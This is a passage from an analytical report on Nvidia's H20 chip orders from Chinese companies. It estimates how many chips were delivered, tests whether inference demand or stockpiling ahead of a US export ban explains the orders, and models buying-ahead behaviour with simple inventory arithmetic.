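| $13,000 | 354,000 | 1,162,000 | 1,231,000 |
| $15,000 | 307,000 | 1,007,000 | 1,067,000 |

The number of chips wanted varies by half a million across this range. The delivered share does not depend on the price if delivered and undelivered chips cost about the same. That share is 30 per cent of the total in Nvidia's accounts and 29 per cent of The Information's figure.

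Estimating the price of a chip from the price of a server could cause a larger error. The South China Morning Post reported that distributors were asking 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan for a server with eight H20s in May 2024, which works out to about $19,000 to $22,400 per chip. If The Information's sources had been adding up server prices, $16 billion would have bought only 710,000 to 840,000 chips. But the $16 billion closely matches Nvidia's own total, which suggests that the sources were counting what Nvidia charged.

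Nvidia's unsold stock provides a partial check on the number of chips. In July 2025, Nvidia still had 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, according to Business Day's sources. Adding the 383,000 it had delivered gives about 1.0 to 1.1 million, or around four-fifths of the 1.26 million wanted. Nvidia had probably not yet built the rest, which would explain part of its $2.6 billion in commitments to suppliers. Most of the undelivered chips therefore existed, which supports the figure of $10.5 billion in lost sales.

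TrendForce's figures fit less well. It reports that Nvidia originally aimed to sell 900,000 to 1 million H20s in all of 2025, whereas the accounts imply 1.26 million by late July. A price of $15,000 per chip would lower that estimate to 1 million and the number of chips delivered to about 307,000. A higher price is plausible because TrendForce also reports that Nvidia moved the H20 to more advanced memory in early 2025. The reported goal could equally be wrong, or Nvidia could have raised it when the orders came in.

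### How the figures can mislead

The most common mistake was to treat orders as sales. On 14 April 2025, Hausenloy (2025) wrote in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* that Nvidia had "sold $16 billion worth" of these chips in the first quarter and that sales would continue. Hausenloy could not have known about the government's notice, which Nvidia received on 9 April but did not disclose until 15 April. But the $16 billion was wrong as a sales figure, because The Information had reported it as orders and warned that Nvidia would benefit only if it could deliver in time.

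Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it mostly covers 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, compared the $12 billion of H20 sales in 2024 with annual revenue of $60.9 billion, which would make the H20 a fifth of Nvidia's business. But that revenue was for fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024, before the chip was widely on sale. Nvidia published its fiscal 2025 revenue, $130.5 billion, a day after Nolan's article. The H20's share of that was 9 per cent.

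The mismatch also affects the delivered share. Neither the analysts' estimate for 2024 nor the $4.6 billion includes chips that Nvidia delivered between 1 and 26 January 2025. At the average pace of 2024, there would have been about 70,000 of these, bringing deliveries from the start of the year to about 450,000. Because delivery took a month or more, few of the 70,000 could have been ordered in 2025, and some of the chips in the $4.6 billion probably went to customers who had ordered in 2024. Nvidia therefore probably filled less than 29 per cent of the early 2025 orders.

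Nvidia's reported revenue from China is an even less reliable guide to how many chips reached the country. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia first reported $5.5 billion, based on where it sent the bill. It later switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, and in its report for the quarter to April 2026 it restated the 2025 figure as $9.7 billion. H20 sales were $4.6 billion under both methods, or 83 per cent of the original total and 48 per cent of the restated one. Nvidia's *Segment Information* similarly raises revenue from China for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion.

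Neither method counts revenue by where the chips end up. If a Chinese company pays through a subsidiary in Singapore for servers that it installs in Malaysia, the first method assigns the revenue to Singapore and the second to China. Hausenloy took the growth in Nvidia's Singapore revenue, to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, as a strong sign that companies were rerouting chips to restricted markets including China. Nikkei reports that less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from products it shipped to Singapore.

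Nvidia also says that over 99 per cent of its revenue from "controlled" data-centre chips billed to Singapore came from orders by American customers. But the H20 is not on its list of controlled chips, so Chinese companies could still have paid for H20s through Singapore. The $4.6 billion figure avoids these problems because Nvidia counted it by product.

The orders may overstate what buyers needed. Nvidia sells largely to server makers and distributors, and internet companies buy through them. A company that doubts its supplier will deliver can ask two suppliers for the same 10,000 chips, planning to cancel whichever order is slower. If both suppliers pass the request on, Nvidia receives orders for 20,000. The distributor who lost promised chips to a higher bidder had good reason to order this way. No public source shows how common double ordering was, and Nvidia might have been unable to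 tell.

Deposits would show how serious the orders were, but Nvidia's quarterly report does not show whether Chinese firms paid early to secure H20s. Customers paid Nvidia $6.2 billion in advance during the quarter, compared with $157 million a year earlier, and the report does not identify them. Nvidia also recognized $6.0 billion of customer advances as revenue that quarter. That is more than its total H20 revenue, so at least $1.4 billion of the advances must have been for other products.

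At the end of the quarter, Nvidia held only $287 million of customer advances for all its products. Unless it had already refunded the money, its customers had paid it little or nothing upfront for the H20s it could not ship. They may have paid deposits to server makers instead. But buyers risk less money by exaggerating an order when they pay no deposit, so the small advances make double ordering somewhat more likely.

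The chips that Nvidia delivered were not necessarily running in data centres. Nvidia books a sale when it supplies a server maker or distributor, which may still have to build, sell and deliver the server. If H3C's notice was genuine, server makers had little stock in March and were passing chips on quickly, but their customers could still have kept the servers in storage. The 383,000 figure is therefore an upper limit on how many of that quarter's deliveries were in use by late April.

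### The effect on estimates of computing power

IFP's *The H20 Problem* contains the best-known estimate of the computing power these orders would add. IFP divided $16 billion by $12,000 per chip to get 1.33 million chips, and concluded that these, if delivered, would more than double China's stock of H20s, which it put at about 1 million. IFP also attributed all the orders to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which makes the buyers look more concentrated than the evidence supports, because The Information had named those three only as examples.

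The table compares IFP's estimate with one based on deliveries. Both start from a stock of 1 million H20s.

| | If all the orders had arrived | Delivered before 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| H20s added | 1,333,000 | 383,000 |
| Added, in H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 57,000 |
| Total H20s in China | 2,333,000 | 1,383,000 |
| Growth in the stock | 133% | 38% |

Counting every H20 ordered as delivered gives about three times the number of new chips that arrived. It overestimates China's total stock of H20s by less, about 70 per cent, because most of them had arrived in 2024. The correction is therefore larger for estimates of how fast China's computing power was growing than for estimates of how much it had.

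The difference matters a lot for deployment, since a company with a third of the chips can serve roughly a third of the users. It matters much less for whether Chinese companies could train a frontier model. About 13,400 H20s would have matched the pace of DeepSeek's V3 run, and Nvidia delivered more than 28 times that many in ten weeks. Even a buyer that received a modest share of those deliveries could have built a large training cluster.

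## Evidence that commercial deployment drove demand

Chinese use of AI models grew enormously while companies were ordering H20s, and the biggest buyers ran many of the services that grew. But the usage measured in early 2025 would have occupied perhaps a tenth of the 1.3 million chips they wanted. Deployment can explain the rest only if the buyers were planning for future traffic or wanted the chips for work that token counts leave out.

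### Users

By 6 February 2025, DeepSeek had stopped developers from adding credit to their accounts for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) attributed the suspension to a lack of server resources after two weeks of heavy traffic. Customers could still spend existing credit, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. When it ended, a DeepSeek representative warned that server capacity would still be tight in the daytime, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

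Published user counts differ. QuestMobile (2025), a Chinese firm that measures app use, reported more than 180 million monthly users for DeepSeek's app in the month after its launch, and more than 100 million for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), a report from the research firm iResearch, shows the number of devices using DeepSeek rising from 18.9 million in January to just over 100 million in March, and the number using Doubao rising from 48.2 million to 74.1 million. *Alibaba’s Quark surpasses ByteDance’s Doubao, DeepSeek as China’s top AI app* (Jiang) describes a March ranking that put Quark first, with nearly 150 million users. Quark was a cloud storage and search service before Alibaba made it an AI assistant, so many of its users probably came for something other than the assistant.

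Daily downloads of DeepSeek's own app fell from over 3 million in February to about 500,000 in March, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch. In the second quarter, downloads dropped 72 per cent but users fell only 9 per cent, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025).

By then other companies were serving DeepSeek's models too. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao passed 5 million daily users eleven days after Tencent added DeepSeek to it, according to QuestMobile. In the *TCEHY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, held in March, Tencent's management reported that Yuanbao's daily users had grown 20-fold from February to March. They also advertised "stable and uncapped access" to leading models, an attractive offer when DeepSeek had been rationing access to its own service. Tencent also began adding AI to its messaging app Weixin, which has 1.4 billion monthly users including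 those of WeChat, the international version. By May, users could add Yuanbao as a contact, and Weixin's search results drew partly on DeepSeek's R1.

Smaller organisations bought their own machines. Reuters' February report on the H20 orders mentioned healthcare and education companies buying servers with DeepSeek's models and H20s installed, and QuestMobile lists carmakers among the firms that announced they were adopting DeepSeek. A hospital could run DeepSeek's full model on its own premises with a single server of eight H20s, which has 768 GB of memory. The model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each, which is more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s or H800s.

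### Spending

Tencent's capital expenditure jumped before DeepSeek became famous. It rose 221 per cent in 2024, to 76.7 billion yuan, with 36.6 billion spent in the last quarter, largely because Tencent bought more GPUs for inference (Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*). That quarter ended three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek may have increased Tencent's demand for inference chips but cannot have created it.

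In the first quarter of 2025 Tencent spent another 27.5 billion yuan, or about $3.8 billion, 91 per cent more than a year earlier. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Tencent planned to spend a percentage of revenue in the "low teens" over the whole year. If revenue continued at the first quarter's rate, that would be roughly 90 billion yuan, or $12 billion to $13 billion, enough to buy several hundred thousand H20s if Tencent bought little else.

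In its March results statement, carried by The Manila Times as *Achieved High Quality Revenue Growth with Sustained Operating Leverage* (2025), the company said that the money would meet internal business needs, train foundation models and support "surging demand for inference". The money was therefore meant for training as well as deployment. A listed company also has reason to emphasize commercial demand when its investors are wondering how it will use its chips.

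In May, Tencent's management said in the *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that limited GPU availability was holding back AI revenue in its cloud business. When an analyst later asked how Tencent would balance investment against rising use, management replied that too much demand for its GPUs would be "a nice problem to have" but "we're not there yet". The two statements are compatible because Tencent gave its own products priority over renting chips to cloud customers, so that spring's shortage affected outside customers but not users of Tencent's chatbot.

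### Tokens

The number of tokens processed is a better measure of how much work the chips did than the number of users. ByteDance has the longest published record of token counts in China. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, gives daily totals for the Doubao family of models.

| | Doubao tokens per day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 (launch) | about 0.12 trillion |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
| September 2025 | over 30 trillion |
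| December 2025 | about 60 trillion |
| March 2026 | over 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | 180 trillion |

The March and September 2025 figures come from KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025), the March 2026 figure from TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026), and the last figure from TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). The launch and December values are calculated from TechNode's statements that use had grown 1,000-fold since launch and doubled in three months.

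The market research firm IDC, cited by KrASIA, put Volcano Engine's share of the tokens processed on Chinese clouds at 49.2 per cent in the first half of 2025. If Doubao's share of all use was similar, China was processing about 26 trillion tokens a day in March. This estimate is rough because Doubao's total probably includes ByteDance's own apps, while IDC's figure covers only the cloud market.

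Official statistics are not useful for this period. The head of the National Data Administration, quoted by the Fujian government (2026), said China used just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end. But Doubao alone was processing 12.7 trillion a day by March, so either its use grew more than tenfold in a few weeks or, more likely, the officials were counting something narrower.

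### What DeepSeek's servers handled

At the start of March 2025, DeepSeek published statistics for one day of its service, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February. The statistics cover all requests to V3 and R1 through the website, the app and the API. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* and The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* both report them.

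- **Chips:** an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, and 2,224 chips at the peak.
- **Input:** 608 billion tokens. For 342 billion of these DeepSeek had the results in a cache, having processed the same text before.
- **Output:** 168 billion tokens.

That is 776 billion tokens a day, or 428 million per H800.

DeepSeek also reports that a server averages 73,700 tokens per second when reading prompts and 14,800 when generating answers. At those speeds, 608 billion input tokens would take 95 servers a full day, and 168 billion output tokens would take 131. The sum is within one of the average number of servers DeepSeek reported, so the figures are consistent and one can convert each phase's server count to H20s separately.

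DeepSeek ran what was, by QuestMobile's count, China's most popular chatbot on surprisingly few chips, about 2,200 H800s at the busiest hour. It had just spent weeks turning away paying developers, so true demand was higher, but a few thousand more chips would probably have relieved the shortage. The shortage is therefore very weak evidence that China needed a million more chips, though commentators reasonably took it as a sign of booming demand.

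### How much a million H20s could serve

The best measurements of DeepSeek's models on H20s come from Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, or one every 45 to 50 milliseconds. Ant promises a similar speed in its middle service tier, with each token arriving in under 50 milliseconds. At that tier, an H20 generates 675 tokens per second across all its users. Conversations on both services averaged nearly 5,000 tokens. When reading prompts, an Ant server processes 16,500 tokens per second, or 2,063 per chip.

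DeepSeek's day of traffic would then have needed:

- **Reading:** 266 billion uncached tokens ÷ (2,063 × 86,400 seconds) = 1,490 H20s
- **Generating:** 168 billion tokens ÷ (675 × 86,400 seconds) = 2,880 H20s

In total, it would take 4,370 H20s to do the work of 1,814 H800s, with each H20 processing 177 million tokens a day. At that rate, a million H20s could serve 177 trillion tokens a day. Doubao, the largest Chinese service to report its volume, processed a fourteenth of that daily volume in March 2025 and did not reach the full amount until June 2026.

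The table varies the assumptions. The last column gives the number of H20s that would have carried all of Doubao's traffic in March 2025.

| Assumption | Million H20s, tokens per day | H20s for Doubao, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant's tested speeds, DeepSeek's traffic | 177 trillion | 72,000 |
| A third of DeepSeek's H800 speed | 140 trillion | 91,000 |
| Ant's speeds, no cache | 123 trillion | 103,000 |
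| 15% of DeepSeek's H800 speed | 64 trillion | 198,000 |
| Ant's speeds, every token an output token | 58 trillion | 218,000 |
| A poorly tuned server | 32 trillion | 392,000 |

The first row is probably too favourable to the H20. Ant ran its tests at full load with requests of uniform length, whereas DeepSeek's averages come from live traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives a prompt-processing speed of 4,026 uncached tokens per second for DeepSeek's H800s. Ant's H20s reached 51 per cent of that speed, although the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H800's computing power. The second row therefore uses the ratio of about a third found when the H20 and the H100 ran the same serving software. The fourth row assumes that computing power is always the limit, which is the worst case the specifications allow if the software is equally good.

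How much computation caching saves depends on the service. DeepSeek avoided reprocessing more than half its input because people kept sending the same text, such as earlier turns of a conversation. A company sorting unrelated documents would save almost nothing. The ratio of input to output matters more. DeepSeek read 3.6 tokens for each one it generated, and a service that mostly writes long answers processes far fewer tokens per chip each day.

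For the last row, *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a vendor's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3.1, reported peaks of 865 output tokens and 4,143 input tokens per second on a server of eight H20s. Ant got about 6.6 times as much output and four times as much input. The vendor tested only one server at a time, with at most 64 simultaneous requests in its best run for output, so its results are more an example of what an ordinary operator might get than a minimum.

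The table leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is how much computing Doubao's models need per token compared with DeepSeek's. A model that uses half as many parameters for each token needs about half the arithmetic. Doubao's traffic could therefore have needed several times fewer or several times more chips than the table suggests, and I know of no public breakdown by model that would settle it.

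Scaling up to the whole country with IDC's share gives about 146,000 H20s at Ant's speeds, or about 800,000 if every operator's performance were as poor as in the last row. China had already received about a million H20s in 2024, in addition to its H800s, so traffic at March 2025 levels did not require the new orders.

### What could fill the gap

A company has to buy enough chips for its busiest hour. DeepSeek's average load was 82 per cent of its peak, but a daytime shortage of servers held that peak down. DeepSeek also moved servers to research and training at night. An operator that left its spare chips idle and kept a safety margin might easily need twice as many chips as its average traffic requires.

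Most operators also had worse software than DeepSeek. Open-source serving software came close to DeepSeek's throughput only in May 2025, when LMSYS published its results on H100s, and Ant's figures for the H20 date from September. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes attention code that ran up to 2.78 times as fast as DeepSeek's own on H20s for very long contexts. Dege works at Tencent, one of the main H20 buyers, and the paper is about running R1 on a single H20 server, so it is direct evidence that Tencent engineers were working on the H20 for inference.

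Servers bought by hospitals and schools would have been used least efficiently, because most of their chips would have been nearly idle at night. If 10,000 institutions each bought one eight-chip server, they would have accounted for 80,000 H20s. The 10,000 is a guess, since nobody has published a count.

Counts of chatbot tokens leave out some commercial work. In May, Tencent gave advertising and content recommendation top priority for its chips. It said AI could raise the share of people who click on certain ads towards 3 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for ordinary ads in a feed. Its advertising revenue that quarter was 32 billion yuan, so even a small improvement could pay for a lot of hardware. Video generation is another heavy use. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai university SUFE, calls it the main driver of the 2026 token totals, so those totals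 are a poor guide to how much text the models were handling.

Expected growth could account for more of the gap than any of these. Doubao's use had risen about 100-fold in the ten months to March 2025, so a buyer is unlikely to have ordered only enough chips for March's traffic. If each of Weixin's 1.4 billion users made five AI searches a day, each with 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the searches would keep 217,000 H20s busy around the clock at Ant's speeds. With 2,000 tokens of output, which is plausible for a reasoning model, they would need 397,000. Leaving room for the busiest hours would double that number. Tencent's traffic was still far below this level in May, but the company might well have wanted to be ready for it.

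A similar calculation can account for all the orders. Doubao's 60 trillion tokens a day in December 2025 would need 338,000 H20s at Ant's speeds. Doubling that for peak load and again for slower software gives 1.35 million, almost exactly the total that Chinese buyers wanted. The match is weak evidence, because multiplying a few guesses can produce nearly any number and ByteDance already owned a great many chips. But the calculation does show that deployment could explain orders of this size if buyers were planning most of a year ahead. Any chips they ordered beyond their expected needs were for stock.

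### Idle data centres

Many Chinese data centres reportedly stood idle when the orders came, as Shilov noted in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. Chinese developers had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* cites reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing resources were unused, a figure that is the top of a range. The TechSpot and EMARKETER articles and Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* all relied on the same MIT Technology Review investigation, so they count as one source.

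Server rental prices support this account. TechSpot reported that the monthly price of renting a machine with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan at the height of the boom to 75,000. The lower price is about $1.80 per chip-hour, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800.

Much of the mismatch arose because local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators built many of the centres, often with little experience and in the hope of subsidies. They planned for a different mix of training and inference from the one customers turned out to want, according to Tom's Hardware. ByteDance could be short of chips for its own services while a provincial developer had machines that nobody would rent. TechSpot describes this combination of a surplus in central and western China and a shortage of chips suited to inference.

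EMARKETER also blames distance, because developers chose remote sites for their cheap power and inference needs quick responses. This explanation is less convincing for chatbots, since light travels through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds and Ant allows its services one to two seconds to produce the first token. Distance matters more for advertising and recommendation, where the system has to choose an item before the page loads.

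The idle H100s are harder to explain. An H100 can do nearly everything an H20 can, and renting one at $1.80 an hour would have been a reasonable way to serve a chatbot. Perhaps the idle H100s were too few and too scattered for a company that needed tens of thousands of chips. None of these articles breaks down the idle capacity by type of chip.

H100 rents fell by more than half, which also suggests that Chinese companies in general were not desperate for training capacity. If they had been, they should have bid for these much faster chips before ordering H20s, and rents should have risen. This is weaker evidence against a single large training effort, because a company that needs all its chips in one cluster cannot use H100s spread across many towns with only a few hundred in each.

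## Buying ahead of an expected ban

Chinese companies had reason to expect a ban on the H20 well before DeepSeek became famous, and people in the industry later said openly that they had stockpiled. A company that expects a ban can order four times its usual number of chips in one quarter without needing more than before. This applies whether the company trains models or serves customers, so the possibility of buying ahead weakens the orders as evidence for either use.

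### The stated reasons

Press reports differ on why companies ordered the chips. In February 2025, Reuters' sources attributed the orders to DeepSeek, though Reuters added that the threat of new controls "could be a factor". In April, The Information wrote that companies had placed the orders "ahead of a potential U.S. ban", which could describe the motive or only the timing. Later that month, Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a cut-off since 2024, which would explain why they wanted a year's supply by the end of May. "Every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance," said an executive at one leading company, who gave as reasons that the chip was legal and performed well.

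Each explanation was convenient for the sources when they gave it. A buyer who admitted to stockpiling in February would have given US officials an argument for acting sooner. By late April the licence requirement was in force, and an executive who claimed to have expected it made the company look well prepared. Some sources may also not have known the motive. Reuters quoted one at a server maker, who would have known about the orders but not necessarily the customers' reasons for them.

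A second Reuters story, Potkin and Mo's *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*, reported on 16 April that major Chinese cloud companies had not known about the new rule and still expected H20 deliveries by the end of the year. Even Nvidia's sales team in China appeared not to know. Yet an executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei that the two companies "knew it was coming". Both accounts can be true if the companies expected a ban at some point but did not know when. They may have asked for all their chips by May and been promised the last of them by December.

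### What buyers could know

The first public warning of an H20 ban came nine months before the licence requirement. In July 2024, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called a ban "highly likely" at Washington's October review of its chip rules, according to Quartz's *Nvidia could find a key part of its China business blocked*. No ban came in October. In November, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) warned that talk of regulating the H20 might lead to more stockpiling. The December controls on high-bandwidth memory did not restrict the H20, but Jefferies told clients to expect further rules, according to *Announced US chip export controls likely not the end, says Jefferies*.

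The risk of a ban rose again within days of DeepSeek's R1 release. Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia’s China sales* reported at the end of January 2025 that the new administration was considering restricting the H20, as Biden's staff had already recommended, but that a decision was probably a long way off. RAND researcher Lennart Heim said in Reuters' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia’s China sales, sources say* that senior officials had been discussing the idea for more than six months. On 29 January, the leaders of the House China Select Committee (2025) cited DeepSeek when they asked the national security adviser to consider controls on the chip. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for controls in February.

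OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025) appeared on 9 April, the day the government privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence. The article was the last public signal of the government's plans. Buyers who followed the news that week would have thought a ban less likely than before, which helps explain why the cloud companies were surprised.

DeepSeek gave Chinese companies two reasons to order chips at almost the same time. They needed chips to serve the users it attracted, and it alarmed Washington, which made a ban more likely. Either reason could equally explain a jump in orders in February. Tencent's extra chip purchases in late 2024 came too early for R1 to have caused them, but Jefferies had already issued its warning by then, so they don't show which reason drove the later orders either.

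### Earlier rushes

Chinese companies had bought ahead of an expected ban before. In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* (2023). About $1 billion was for delivery that year, including some 100,000 A800s, and the rest was for 2024. The companies feared that Washington would ban the A800, as it did in October. The day after Washington announced the ban, Morningstar's analyst Colello noted in *Nvidia* (2023) that Chinese customers might have "front-loaded orders", so investors already knew that such orders could overstate demand.

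The way that rush ended probably influenced the next one. Nvidia was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the new rules were due to take effect in mid-November, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Lim (2023), *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. On 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had put the rules into force at once, which left more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 in doubt. Buyers learned that they could not rely on an announced grace period and that only delivered chips were safe. After that, it made sense to ask for a year's supply of H20s by the end of May.

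Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese firms began buying more high-bandwidth memory from Samsung in early 2024 because they expected new American controls, according to *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). The controls came that December. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. Some of this was ordinary demand, since Huawei was already using Samsung's memory in its own AI chips.

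In 2023 a Baidu employee told the Financial Times that without Nvidia's chips the company could not train any large language model. In 2025 the sources talked mainly about running DeepSeek's models, but the companies responded to the threat of a ban in much the same way as in 2023.

### A small inventory model

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains that when the price of a good is about to rise, buying early makes sense if storing the good costs less than the price increase. A ban works like a very large price rise, except that the buyer doesn't know whether it will happen.

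Suppose an internet company adds 25,000 H20s to its data centres every quarter and normally orders them as it needs them. It hears that Washington will decide by the end of this quarter whether to ban H20 sales to China, and it thinks a ban is 60 per cent likely. If there is no ban, the threat is over and the company can buy as before. Assume for now that Nvidia can deliver any order before the decision.

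- **Cost of holding stock:** $1,000 per chip per quarter, about 8 per cent of a $12,000 price. Most of this is lost value, as better chips come out while this one sits in a warehouse.
- **Cost of going without:** $6,000 for each chip the company needs after a ban and doesn't have, either in lost business or in the extra cost of a substitute.

The company should buy a chip now for use in a later quarter if

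quarters in storage × holding cost < probability of a ban × cost of going without

The right-hand side is 0.6 × $6,000, or $3,600. Storing a chip costs $3,000 for three quarters and $4,000 for four, so it is worth buying up to three quarters ahead. The company therefore adds 75,000 chips for the next three quarters to this quarter's 25,000, raising its order to 100,000 even though it needs no more chips than before.

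| Quarter | Orders without a threat | Orders if the threat passes | Orders if the ban comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |

In all three cases the company installs 25,000 chips in each of the first four quarters. Someone who saw only the first quarter's orders would conclude that the company's need had quadrupled.

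The costs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table shows the company's order as a multiple of its normal order.

| Probability of a ban | Going without costs $6,000 | Going without costs $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 6 | 11 |

If running short of chips would be expensive enough, even an unlikely ban can change a buyer's orders. Evidence for this comes from the 1990s, when the US Congress could vote each year to end China's normal tariff treatment. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) found that American imports from China rose in the months before the vote and fell afterwards, especially for goods that are easy to store. Where the tariff might have gone up by 10 per cent, imports rose by about 4 per cent. In the version published in 2024, Alessandria and colleagues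 estimate that importers saw only about a 3.2 per cent chance each year that the higher tariffs would take effect.

The formula doesn't include the purpose of the chips. Purpose could matter indirectly, since a laboratory halfway through a training project might lose more from a shortage than a chatbot operator, who can make users wait. But an outsider who doesn't know the size of that loss, or how likely the buyer thought a ban was, can't infer the chips' purpose from the size of the order.

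An outsider also cannot tell growth in demand from buying ahead, because the size of an order is the quarterly need multiplied by the number of quarters it covers. An order for 100,000 chips could cover four quarters at 25,000, two at 50,000, or one at 100,000. Orders in early 2025 were roughly four to five times Nvidia's average quarterly H20 shipments in 2024, and growth, buying ahead, or a mix of the two could produce such a jump.

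Nikkei's source offers one way to separate growing demand from early buying. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted about a million chips, enough for about 15 months at their 2024 pace. If they considered that a year's supply, they expected to need about 25 per cent more chips than in 2024, and the rest of the increase came from ordering earlier. That growth looks low given how fast the use of AI was rising. The source may simply have been comparing the request with the million H20s that Nvidia shipped to all its customers in 2024.

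The jump in orders is larger if supply is limited. Lee and colleagues describe suppliers who ration a scarce product by giving every customer the same percentage of its order. If the company expects to receive half of what it orders, it has to order 200,000 chips, eight times its normal order, to get 100,000. In the 1980s, orders for memory chips shot up because customers expected a shortage, not because they were using more. Slow delivery also encourages early orders. New chip orders typically took three to six months to ship, according to the Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, so a company that feared a ban in the summer had to order in the winter.

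### Telling stockpiles from growth

The delivery dates buyers requested would be good evidence of whether they were buying ahead of a ban, because a company buying for growing traffic wants chips when it has the buildings and power to run them. According to one anonymous source, buyers requested a year's supply by the end of May, which points to buying ahead.

Spending on buildings, power equipment and cooling, which Washington was not threatening to ban, would also help show whether a company needed more chips or was only buying early. A company that needs four times as many chips needs more of these too, while one that is only buying early does not. Tencent planned to spend about 90 billion yuan in 2025, less than a fifth more than it spent in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a several-fold rise in its yearly need for chips. It fits better with Tencent buying much of the year's supply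 at the start, although it may also have planned cautiously because it doubted that the chips would arrive.

Rental prices are harder to use as evidence. H20 rents should have risen if companies urgently needed computing power, and stayed the same if they were buying chips early and storing them. But Gupta and colleagues found in November 2024 that Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent did not offer H20s on their clouds, so there is hardly any earlier price to compare with.

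The most direct evidence of stockpiling would be a count of unused chips, but nobody has published one. Executives' statements about stockpiles are a poor substitute, because a company can keep using the same chips. In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its model (Deng, *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*). Eighteen months later, he said it had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations" (Sun, 2025, *Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile for AI Model Training*). Lau's "stockpile" evidently included chips that Tencent was already using and would use again for the next model.

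Insiders told the Financial Times in May 2025 that Chinese companies' stocks of Nvidia chips could sustain AI development until around early 2026. The H20s delivered in 2025 were too few to last that long. Between late January and 9 April, Nvidia delivered about 190,000 more than it would have at the 2024 pace, or roughly ten weeks' extra supply. If the insiders were right, companies had probably started stockpiling in 2024, as Nikkei reported, or were counting spare capacity on chips they had already installed.

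There is also some evidence that Tencent, at least, did not hoard large numbers of idle chips. The company was short of chips for its cloud customers in May 2025, and a year later it still did not have enough to meet outside demand, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. If it had tens of thousands of unused H20s, it could have rented them out, unless it was saving them for its own products.

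The best way to distinguish stockpiling from growing demand would have been to see whether orders slumped once the threat of a ban had passed. The licence requirement made this impossible in the spring of 2025 because it cut off both stockpilers and growing companies.

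## Training models on a chip sold for inference

A company could stockpile H20s before deciding how to use them. The chip can train models, though slowly for its price, and Tencent had apparently used it for at least some training by November 2024, three months before the surge in orders. H20s can also help with training indirectly, by generating text for a model to learn from or by handling customer traffic so that better chips are free for training. These indirect uses made more sense than pretraining on H20s for a company that already owned H800s, but from outside they look much like ordinary deployment.

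### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model, in early November 2024. It has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. *Hunyuan Large*, Tencent's download page for the model, gives these figures but does not name the training chips. According to Gupta and colleagues, however, Tencent wrote in the README published with the code that it had trained the model on H20s.

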